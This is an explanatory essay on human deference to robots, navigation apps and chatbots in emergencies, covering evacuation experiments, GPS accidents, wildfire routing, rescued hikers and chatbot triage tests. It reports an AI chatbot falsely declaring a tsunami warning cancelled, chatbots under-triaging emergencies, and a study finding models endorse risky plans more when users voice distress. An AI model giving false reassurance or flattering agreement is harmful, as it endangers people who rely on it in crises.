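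The evidence that giving a relevant reason makes people more likely to follow the robot is stronger, but the rise from 12% to 44% probably overstates the effect. The group with no message came from the 2019 experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the others. In the 2020 experiment, the share of people who followed the robot doubled from 22% with no reason to 44% with the claim about the closest exit, a significant difference (p = 0.018). That was almost as high as the share who followed the crowd, about 46%.

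But the claim was no more accurate than "This exit is closer" had been, because the two exits were again equally far away. Participants could not see either exit, so they could not quickly check. In both experiments, a relevant but misleading reason persuaded people. This is worrying because chatbots can produce a relevant reason for almost any route.

Across the four message groups, 47% of people said they chose the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only about 31% reached the corridor it was leading to. Some may have set off behind the robot and then changed their minds. Researchers who rely only on self-reports could therefore overestimate how often people follow a machine.

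A second experiment, which analysed 116 people, compared the one-sentence claim about the closest exit with a five-sentence version. The longer message added that the robot knew where the emergency was, had learned all of the building's exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. It persuaded slightly fewer people (39% compared with 42%), but the difference could easily be chance. It also added 7.5 seconds to the time people took to get out, which was typically a little over 30 seconds in the first experiment. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.05, so the evidence for the delay is weaker than the reported p-value implies.

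### Newer tests with physical robots

The COVID-19 pandemic postponed the team's plans to repeat this work in a real building. When they resumed, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, tested 112 people using a smoke alarm that sounded without warning. According to Nayyar and Wagner, a robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article. When the alarm went off, the person could follow the robot's guidance or leave the way they had come in. The robot's exit was further away and less familiar, but about 95% of participants followed the robot.

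This study is much better evidence than the 26-person corridor experiment that physical robots can attract nearly everyone. It also casts doubt on the online results for robots that only point. The study included both pointing and leading robots, and the overall rate could hardly have reached 95% if pointing had worked as badly as it did online.

However, the published descriptions mention neither an earlier mistake by the robot nor a crowd going the other way. Some participants evacuated in groups, which is different from meeting a group that has chosen another exit. Nayyar and Wagner planned a test in which actors ignore the robot's directions, but no results from such a test appear to have been published since. The strongest evidence that a crowd can draw people away from a robot guide therefore still comes from experiments that participants completed on their computers.

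Not all physical robots attract people so easily. Wagner's 2021 review describes another team's evacuation experiment, in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

Virtual reality could combine some of the strengths of both methods. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes scenes with a spreading fire or a gunman, in which a robot makes obvious mistakes and later guides people away from marked exits. Participants learn beforehand that they may leave by any exit without the robot, which should reduce the pressure to obey it. Eye tracking would show whether they see the exit signs and ignore them or never notice them, which the corridor test did not show. The paper reports no results. In an announcement for a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*,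 Wagner said that people tend to over-trust robots, but gave no figures.

### From a robot to a phone

A chatbot may be easier to ignore because it has no body. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. In online simulations, people were also much more likely to follow a robot instead of the crowd when it led the way than when it pointed. The visitor's phone can't walk ahead of her, so if she follows its advice, she has to push east through the crowd on her own.

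Someone who consults a general-purpose chatbot also has less reason to think that anyone responsible has approved the advice. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" looks like part of the building's safety equipment, and people may assume that whoever installed it gave it the floor plan. The volunteers in the corridor also had the experimenters' implied approval. A general-purpose chatbot has neither advantage. A chatbot that the building's owner provides for emergencies might have both, so results for one kind of chatbot may not apply to the other.

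Other differences could make the visitor more likely to defer. She asked for advice, while the robots offered it to everyone, whether or not they felt they needed it. The robots in the 2020 study also displayed one fixed message, whereas a chatbot can respond to her doubts with further reasons. Misleading reasons may be just as persuasive here as they were in the virtual office.

A person's past experience with a chatbot also matters, but only if they noticed its mistakes. Online participants could see that a robot had gone wrong when it circled an office, and only 12% then followed it instead of the crowd, compared with 45% for a robot that had made no mistakes. A wrong answer about history or nutrition looks much like a right one, so someone who has unknowingly received many wrong answers may treat the chatbot as participants treated the robot that had made no mistakes.

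If the visitor notices an error in the corridor, she may tell the chatbot that there is smoke at the east door, and it may apologise and send her to another stairwell. The apology would reach her while she is choosing where to go, which is when apologies worked in the virtual office. It would be useful if the chatbot had taken the smoke into account. But the virtual robot's apology regained people's trust without giving them any new information about the exits.

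## Drivers and hikers led into danger by navigation apps and chatbots

Unlike the people in the robot experiments, who could choose the wrong exit safely, drivers who follow a navigation app or in-car GPS unit can get hurt. Many have hours to notice that something is wrong, so their accidents show how a small error grows.

Knudson's *Death by GPS in the desert* reports that Charlie Callagan, the wilderness coordinator of Death Valley National Park in California, began to call such accidents "death by GPS". He had seen visitors rent cars with GPS units they did not understand, then trust the units in remote areas.

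### How a wrong turn becomes a disaster

These incidents often start with an error in the map. KUNC's *The GPS* (2011) describes a GPS screen in Death Valley showing a road that had disappeared some 40 years earlier. At least one driver had tried to follow it.

Some drivers keep following a GPS route after seeing signs that it is wrong. A family from Nevada used their GPS to find the shortest way home after visiting a park. It led them down what looked like a small path, then directed them to turn where there was no road. They drove in circles for hours, and a helicopter crew found them three days later.

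In a fatal case from August 2009, a nurse from Las Vegas took her 11-year-old son camping in Death Valley National Park. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boy’s death in Death Valley National Park leaves questions*, she turned onto a 30-mile gravel road that requires four-wheel drive and soon had a flat tyre. She changed it, left the old one at the roadside and drove on. Near the end of the road, where it bends sharply right, she went left onto a track that was not on the park's maps. The Jeep sank into a collapsed animal burrow and got stuck.

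They had 24 half-litre bottles of water and some snacks, and the temperature reached 119°F (48°C). She had earlier texted her family about the flat tyre, but when she climbed to higher ground to look for a phone signal, she found none. Her son died four days after they set out. A ranger found her the next day by following tracks from the discarded tyre, according to the National Park Service's *Morning Report* (2009).

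The GPS unit's role here is less certain than the phrase "death by GPS" suggests. The official report does not mention a GPS unit. Associated Press' *Boy, 11, dies after getting stranded in Death Valley* reports that the mother told rescuers she had relied on its directions, and the ranger who found her later told Knudson the same. But a park spokesman said at the time that officials did not know whether the device was wrong or she had misread it. She had no map or compass to check it against.

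Just after the flat tyre, turning back would have cost her little. By the bend she was almost 30 miles in. Some arithmetic shows why a driver in that position might keep going. Suppose a road is 30 miles long, the alternative is a 50-mile detour from its start, and a driver can find out whether the road is blocked only at the far end. After d miles, turning back gives the shorter expected drive only if:

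chance that the road is blocked > (2d + 20) / 80

The driver's threshold for turning round is 25% at the start of the road, 50% after 10 miles and 75% after 20 miles. A warning sign that would have made her turn round at the start is not enough further along, even if she reasons well about distance.

But the formula leaves out fuel. Suppose she started with enough for 100 miles. If the road is blocked, driving to the end, returning and taking the detour would take 110 miles, so she has to turn back by mile 25 to have enough fuel for the detour. If at mile 20 she thinks there is a 60% chance that the road is blocked, going on gives the shorter expected drive but also a 60% chance of running out of fuel in the desert.

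Fear of running out of fuel can also prompt a worse decision. In July 2023, two men navigating by GPS took a wrong turn in Death Valley and drove back and forth on a gravel road for about three hours. Around midnight, worried about fuel, they tried to cut straight across a salt flat to a paved road, according to the National Park Service's *Man treated for heat illness after illegally driving off-road* (2023). The car got stuck in mud after 0.9 miles. One man walked about 19 miles before other visitors picked him up, and the other went to the hospital with heat illness. Leaving the road was their most dangerous decision, and they apparently made it themselves.

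### What 158 news reports show

No agency seems to have counted such accidents. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, contacted police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany and found no authoritative records. They used newspaper reports instead, as public health researchers do for rare events.

The researchers searched a news database for stories in English from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and duplicates, 158 separate incidents remained. Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified the incidents.

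| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash | 90 |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

The incidents killed 52 people, but many of those deaths had little to do with obeying bad instructions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the about 44 fatal incidents. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

The study also classified technical causes where the articles gave enough detail. In 53% of those cases, the map had missing or wrong information about a road, most often its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. The road usually existed, but it was unsuitable for the vehicle or the weather. A British family spent four days stuck in the Australian outback after heavy rain turned an unsealed road to mud. They had followed the GPS because they thought it was showing them a significant shortcut.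 People who believe a machine knows more than they do can take an odd instruction as a sign that it does.

Navigation screens sometimes show a car on the road when it isn't. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so the software usually moves the car's position on the map to the nearest road. Lin and colleagues think this probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks beside a road. In the dark, a driver who checked the screen would have seen her car on the road, so she needed evidence from outside the device to notice the mistake.

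News reports are a poor guide to how common these incidents are. Lin and colleagues do not know what share of all incidents their 158 represent. Newspapers may be more likely to report fatal accidents, which would make navigation errors look deadlier than they are. But when a driver dies alone, there may be no evidence that a GPS unit was involved. Almost all the articles came from five English-speaking countries.

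Journalists' choice of stories can also distort comparisons. Of the crashes in the study, 57% involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American police reports. Navigation errors may cause more crashes into walls and low bridges, but reporters also have more reason to mention the GPS when a lorry gets wedged under a bridge than when two cars collide at a junction.

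Lin and colleagues conclude that drivers are at substantially greater risk away from home, because people from outside the area were involved in 78% of the incidents where the researchers could tell where people were from. To support that conclusion, the figure must be compared with visitors' share of all trips made with navigation switched on. If that share were also 78%, visitors and local people would face the same risk per trip.

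### When the fastest route leads to a fire

Only three of the incidents in the study involved a temporary blockage. Such blockages are the main danger in a wildfire, when a driver may have very little time to check the route.

In December 2017, the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explains what went wrong with Waze, a Google-owned navigation app that relies heavily on information from other drivers. When the app detects heavy traffic, it sends people down quieter streets, but some streets near the fire were quiet because everyone had fled.

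A person might take an empty street as a social cue that something is wrong, but the app treated it only as a street without traffic. The earlier calculation about a robot and a crowd assumed that their errors were unrelated. That assumption failed in Los Angeles, where the app's error followed from the crowd's good judgement, because the more completely people left a street, the better it seemed as a route.

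Good evidence shows that apps proposed dangerous routes during the Skirball Fire. A USA Today reporter who asked Waze for a way round the closed motorway got directions into Bel Air, towards the fire, but a police officer at the junction was turning cars away. Officials said that apps had sent some drivers into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Orange County Coast's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* describes a motion in which a city councillor made a similar complaint and said the apps also caused congestion where officials were closing streets.

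It is unclear whether anyone reached a fire by following an app. In Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police spokeswoman said that the department knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire, and that its warning was preventive. Apps may have sent drivers toward the fires, and roadblocks may have stopped them. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials at closed roads had to turn back cars that apps had sent there.

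The apps were wrong partly because closures reached them late. KPCC reports that information from officers on the ground went through several checks before the city passed it to Waze, and that the apps received no data on the evacuation zone's borders. A Waze spokeswoman said that the affected neighbourhoods would normally show as off limits within an hour or two, which is far too long in a fast-moving fire. By Thursday, the day after the fire closed the motorway, Waze showed about 110 closed road segments, or about 150 according to Carrier Management (2017).

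After reports that the police wanted drivers to avoid navigation apps, an officer clarified that people could use them "with caution" near the fires. CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) adds that police had posted officers at key junctions. Like the fire warden in the virtual metro station, these officers were visible and had clear authority, but they could also physically stop a car. We therefore can't tell whether the drivers they stopped would otherwise have gone on towards the smoke.

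The news reports provide little evidence about deference under time pressure, because few describe what drivers could see when they followed a route, and many of the people complaining were commuters rather than evacuees. A driver who follows an app onto a side street before any smoke is in view has received bad advice. She is deferring to the app only if she notices the smoke or the empty road and still follows the route.

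The companies have since added warnings. Boise State Public Radio's *Google Maps to show wildfire locations, emergency contacts* (2021) reported a new map layer for active fires. Google now also shows an alert when a driver selects a route into an area affected by a crisis, though according to its help page, the real edge of a fire may be several miles from the outline on the map.

When officials give Waze the boundaries of an evacuation zone in advance, the app avoids the zone by default, even if the detour takes longer. If they draw the zone during the emergency, the app warns people whose destination is inside it but may still send others through until the map is up to date. Waze's help page lists advance zones only for New York City, Virginia Beach, Florida, South Carolina and Georgia. A commuter crossing Los Angeles during a new fire could therefore still get a route like the one in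 2017, unless someone has marked the roads as closed.

Navigation apps and chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. In *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini*, Moore (2025), a director at Google, announced that drivers could talk to the company's chatbot, Gemini, inside the app, and compared it to "a knowledgeable friend in the passenger seat". A driver who doubts a route could ask Gemini about it aloud, which might help if Gemini has newer information than the map. If it relies on the same outdated data, it may only repeat the map's mistake more persuasively.

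### Hikers who planned with a chatbot

The best-known chatbot cases so far involve hikers. In spring 2025, two people had to be rescued from Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver. *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they had consulted ChatGPT, were wearing sneakers and did not realise there could still be snow in early May.

OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the chatbot's output was "inaccurate or insufficiently detailed", but an AI system wrote that summary. Neither account quotes what ChatGPT told the hikers. It may have failed to mention snow, or the hikers may have ignored a warning or asked only for a route. If ChatGPT left out the snow, the hikers' mistake resembles an omission error.

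In 2026, three 20-year-olds climbed Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in California, after planning the trip with Gemini. The county sheriff's office said the chatbot advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required" (Simons, 2026, *Hikers found out the hard way why you shouldn't trust AI*).

The hikers left their camp at 3 a.m. and expected to reach the summit at 11 a.m. The standard advice on the mountain is to turn round if you have not reached the top by midday. At noon they were an hour behind their plan, but they kept climbing and arrived at about 7 p.m. On the way down in the dark, they phoned the sheriff's office for directions, then strayed into a neighbouring canyon. One of them hurt his knee. They spent the night there, and rescuers brought them down the next morning.

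Gemini's advice about supplies made the hikers' long day harder, although the sheriff's office noted that the shortage mattered especially because the climb took much longer than planned. The decision to continue after midday was probably more important, and there is no evidence that a chatbot encouraged it. People ignored turnaround times on mountains long before chatbots existed. It is also unclear whether the hikers disregarded the sheriff's directions. Tangermann writes that they "opted" to leave the route, while Simons writes that they got lost.

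Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reports that the hikers partly blamed their poor planning on their reliance on Gemini. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre on the mountain, gave them credit for doing some research but said, "I think they kind of turned their brains off."

Meyers also described a camper who pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted she could stay because AI had told her so. Unlike the hikers' mistakes, this is a clear case of deference, because the sign in front of her contradicted the advice. But she was in no danger and had plenty of time.

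Most of these errors began during planning, when no one was in a hurry. The Shasta hikers could have phoned the ranger station days earlier, and a weather report or a recent photograph might have warned the pair near Vancouver about snow. The same was true in Death Valley, where a park spokesman said after the boy's death in 2009 that people often make their deadliest mistakes before leaving home, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Danger lurks for visitors in Death Valley National Park*. These errors look more like complacency than deference under stress, and they fit the account that people gradually check a machine less because it has usually been right.

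Unlike the hikers, the visitor in the burning building did no planning, and she asks her question when the danger is already close. The hikers' experience is more relevant to her existing habits than to whether she would follow a chatbot towards visible smoke.

### The trips that nobody reports

The news doesn't cover drivers who arrive safely or hikers who get good advice from a chatbot. Lin and colleagues point out that navigation technology has probably saved many lives by guiding people to help or keeping them from getting lost. No incident count includes all three figures needed to estimate the risk: how many trips people make with these tools, how many of those trips end badly, and how often similar people get into trouble without the tools.

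As chatbots become common, it matters more to compare AI use among rescued climbers with AI use among all climbers. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Suppose a quarter of the climbers on Mount Shasta also use it. The mountain averages a dozen rescues a year, so about three would involve AI users even if the technology made no difference. Six would be a reason for concern, though beginners may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to need rescuing.

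One tool can also get the blame in headlines for a decision based on several. After a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia, news stories focused on his use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He later said he had also consulted Google Maps and AllTrails, a hiking app.

Rescue totals do not yet show whether chatbots are leading more hikers into danger. Peterson reports that calls to search and rescue in Wyoming fell from 466 in 2025 to 312 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers less than ten months. At the same rate, the full year would bring about 385 calls, fewer than in 2025 but slightly more than the 377 in 2024. On Mount Shasta, 2026 was on course to be an average year. The mountain has only about 12 rescues a year, and that total can easily vary by three or four through chance, so even a 25% increase caused by chatbots could go unnoticed.

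## How good chatbot answers are in an emergency

News reports about stranded hikers seldom quote the chatbot's answers, so readers usually can't tell whether the advice was bad. Researchers can learn more by asking specific models a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with what experts recommend.

The visitor at the corridor door needs correct advice that fits the building as it is now, arrives within seconds and is short enough to read. If the chatbot cannot determine which stairwell is safe, its answer has to state that clearly. These demands can conflict. For example, searching for current information takes time, and a warning about uncertainty makes the answer longer.

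### Current local facts

A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Without a search tool, it has only what the user has typed and what it learned from training data that its developers collected months earlier. It can explain why people should avoid lifts in a fire, because that advice has hardly changed in years, but it has no information about a fire that started this morning beyond what the user types.

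A chatbot with live search adds text from web pages or database entries to the question before the model answers. The answer can then be current, but only if someone has published the information, the search finds it and the model summarises it correctly. When there is a fire on the fourth floor of an office building, usually nobody has published anything about it yet.

Questions about wildfires should be easier for chatbots to answer because agencies publish updates, but one official chatbot gave outdated information. In May 2025, the California Governor's Office announced Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot that answers from the website of the state's fire agency, Cal Fire. The announcement, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), promised "near-real-time emergency information". Journalists at CalMatters tested the chatbot the following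 month, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*. It correctly listed the active fires but said the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres, was 50% contained. That figure was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained.

This error made the fire look worse than it was. If a fire is spreading, the same six-day delay makes it look smaller or further away, which is much more dangerous.

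The chatbot's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It listed supplies when asked "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" When the journalists asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it offered only a link, sometimes after saying it was unsure which items to pack. Two of those three terms appeared on the linked website.

The chatbot could not report evacuation orders. Issac Sanchez, a Cal Fire spokesman, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to. He said that if a fire had no orders, the chatbot should answer that there didn't appear to be any. That answer is safe only if the chatbot has a complete, current list of orders. Otherwise, it could falsely reassure people when an order is missing from its data, so "I'm not sure" is the better reply.

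*Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the agency needed live data feeds and a page of approved answers instead of a chatbot. Live feeds would have fixed the containment figure, with or without a chatbot. The uneven answers about supplies are a different problem, because the right list was already on the website.

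Cal Fire was revising its chatbot's answers while CalMatters was testing them. The chatbot had no reply to "What can you help me with?" in early May but had one by mid-June. The agency plans to keep it running until at least 2027, so the 2025 results may no longer describe it well.

A chatbot with access to live posts and news can make a worse mistake. In July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia, the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the authorities had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after its false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

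A person who received only the false answer could not tell that a neighbour was getting the opposite one. Users also complained about wrong safety information in the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google replied that its search updates quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert. The tsunami did no major damage, and The Star does not report that anyone stayed in danger because of either company's answers.

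### Whether the advice is correct

The closest large tests of emergency advice come from medicine, where researchers have examined how well chatbots triage cases, or judge their urgency. A chatbot can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm, and it could make either mistake outside medicine too, such as when a user reports smelling smoke.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, appeared to do poorly in the best-known test. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses to 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that were safe to monitor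 at home, though it never recommended an emergency department for those cases.

The 52% figure is based on two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but underrated ones that were still developing. In the asthma case, it included the patient's raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing breathing, in its answers but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

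A faint smell of smoke is also an early sign of a problem that may get worse. It is unknown whether chatbots underrate it in the same way.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the 52% came from the test itself, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The researchers gave the basic versions of the same four emergency cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models missed 17% of the emergencies in the original format, 50% when the patient used everyday language and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the same everyday message ended with a demand for a single letter.

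All the free answers scored as misses recommended same-day care, often adding that the patient should go straight to an emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom returned. The scoring put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor who reviewed 23 free answers, mostly difficult ones, rated 20 as safe and did not agree that the patient in the asthma case had to go to an emergency department.

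The objection is convincing about the 52% figure, which is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that the chatbots' advice is adequate. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from changes in the advice itself. In one version of the asthma case, most answers fell short of the official standard in every format.

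Tests with more emergencies have found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, the advice was not urgent enough 8% of the time from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. When the researchers asked all 150 questions again in new conversations, the share of questions with consistent clinical advice ranged from 85% for Grok to 94% for ChatGPT.

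*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. They missed only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. But each chatbot received a message that contained every relevant fact and was typically more than 500 words long, which nobody in a smoke-filled corridor would write.

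*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the British health service's online symptom checker. Both chatbots recommended hospital for all five emergency cases. The symptom checker did so for four, but suggested a call with a nurse for the fifth, an eye emergency. Five cases are too few to rank the tools.

### Misses against false alarms

A chatbot that always advises going to hospital will never miss an emergency, so the rate of misses means little without the rate of false alarms. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) measured both for 11 models in *CARE-Bench*. They rebuilt real medical questions as messages that reveal more of the case at each step, and checked the models' advice each time. The models had no special instructions. "Urgent" in the table means care the same day or sooner.

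| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.5% | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 25.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
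| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

Models that missed fewer urgent cases generally raised more false alarms, so they seem to differ more in how cautious they are than in how well they tell urgent cases from others. There were only 51 urgent cases, so small differences between models mean little. A limit on answer length may also have cut off some advice.

How much someone should trust a reassuring answer also depends on how likely an emergency was before they asked. Suppose 1,000 people consult GPT-5.5 and 50 of them have an urgent problem. At the rates in the table, it correctly sends 42 of the 50 to urgent care and misses 8. It also sends 174 of the other 950, who don't need urgent care. About one in five of its urgent warnings is correct, but only 1% of the people it reassures have an urgent problem.

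If 500 of the 1,000 have an urgent problem instead, the same model's urgent warnings are correct 82% of the time, and 16% of the people it reassures are in danger. Its reassurance is wrong 16 times as often as in the first group. Someone who smells smoke and hears an alarm is more like the people in the second group, so "it's probably nothing" should comfort her much less than it would comfort someone with a mild headache.

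### Asking, or leaving the decision to the user

Sometimes a chatbot should ask a question before giving advice. In *CARE-Bench*, when a message left out facts needed for a safe recommendation, the models asked for them only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending a routine medical visit too soon.

About 60% of the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected dealt with missing facts by making the advice depend on something the patient had to check, such as a blood sugar reading. This figure is approximate because they counted the answers using keywords.

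A conditional answer could suit the visitor well. The chatbot doesn't need a floor plan to say "Take the nearest stairs unless there is smoke or the door is hot, and don't use the lift", and this answer prompts her to make the check that people who rely on automation tend to skip. "Take the east stairwell" requires knowledge the chatbot probably lacks and gives her no reason to look. If the chatbot asked her a question instead, she would have to type and wait again, so a conditional answer is usually better in a corridor.

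Conditional advice can also fail, because it leaves the judgement to a person who may be frightened or unable to make the check. A patient without a meter can't follow an instruction that depends on a blood sugar reading. Smoke under a door is easier to check for, but a corridor can have smoke at both ends.

### Speed and priorities

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This often improves accuracy on hard problems, but it makes the user wait, and a web search adds to the wait.

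*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user mentions a deadly emergency but asks for something else. It combined ten algebra problems with 15 situations, from a noisy airport to a failed parachute. In one situation, the user's face is going numb and the room smells of burnt toast. Every message continued with "Anyway, can you help me with this assignment" and the problem.

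The models were mostly small: Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the nano and mini versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. In the most dangerous situations, Llama left the algebra unsolved in up to about 80% of cases, often telling the user to call emergency services. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost always solved it. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, and by then the visitor would have had to choose a stairwell.

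Lanzeray and colleagues suggest that training models to reach correct answers has made them ignore everything else. Their results fit this only partly, because GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before it answers, was among the worst. They acknowledge they can't establish the cause without access to the companies' training data.

Their measure also makes some answers look worse than they are. It counts a response as a failure if it contains a solution to the algebra problem, even if a warning comes first. Claude and Gemini often wrote a warning to call the emergency number, then the algebra, then a reminder to stay safe. A user who sees the first warning can stop reading there. But the warning still arrives late if the model reasons about the algebra before writing anything.

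The visitor asks about the fire itself, so a chatbot is unlikely to overlook it. The test is more relevant to the office worker who smells something burning, stays at his desk and mentions it while asking for help with a spreadsheet. If the chatbot only fixes the spreadsheet, he may take its silence about the smell as a sign that all is well, which would be an omission error. Larger and newer models might do better, but these results can't show whether they do.

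### Length

Chatbots tend to give long answers. In Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo's *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), four models advised simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia, and 89% of the models' turns were longer than 160 words. The study counted turns over 160 words as long because acute stress makes it harder for people to take in new information.

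The table converts average turn length into reading time at 238 words per minute, the rate *CARE-Bench* cites for adults reading silently.

| Model | Average words per turn | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 70 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 79 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 89 seconds |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 148 seconds |

In ten seconds, the visitor could read about 40 words, which is about one-seventh of DeepSeek's average reply and less than a tenth of Mistral's.

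These were conversations about grief and worry, in which a long reply may be unwelcome but rarely keeps the user from escaping danger. A chatbot might well give a shorter reply to a question about an exit. Users can also skim, so the order of an answer matters as much as its length.

*CARE-Bench* reproduces an example. The user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" and ChatGPT-5.5 replied with 195 words. It first told the user to sit or lie down, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911, followed by common harmless causes and, finally, questions about the symptoms. Hua, Na and Ayubcha criticise the reply for leaving the questions until last, because they consider them the right next step. A reader would need about 40 seconds to reach the questions.

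But someone who read only the first sentence would still have done something sensible. In a fire, an answer that starts with what to do and then gives the reasons could be useful even if it is too long to finish. If it starts by comparing the two stairwells, she may have to move before she reaches the recommendation. Extra explanation displayed by a robot also slowed people down in the virtual office.

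### Agreement with a frightened user

If the visitor writes that she is terrified and wants to follow everyone west, a chatbot might agree simply because she seems to want it to. Researchers call this sycophancy.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encourage risky plans more strongly when users express distress. Simulated users described a risky plan, such as leaving a steady job to write full time on a side income of about $75 a month, and asked the model to confirm it was a good choice. Some users gave only the facts over several messages. Others gave the same facts but also said they felt exhausted, lonely or desperate. Another model then scored how strongly each answer encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100.

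| Model | Facts only | With emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

The average score rose from 18.6 to 31.5. Five of the six models became more encouraging, and the small drop for Claude Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Most answers still leaned towards caution, since only Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged above 50. Two people who scored a sample of the answers gave scores about 24 points higher than the scoring model did, but they broadly agreed with it about which answers were more encouraging. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than their scores.

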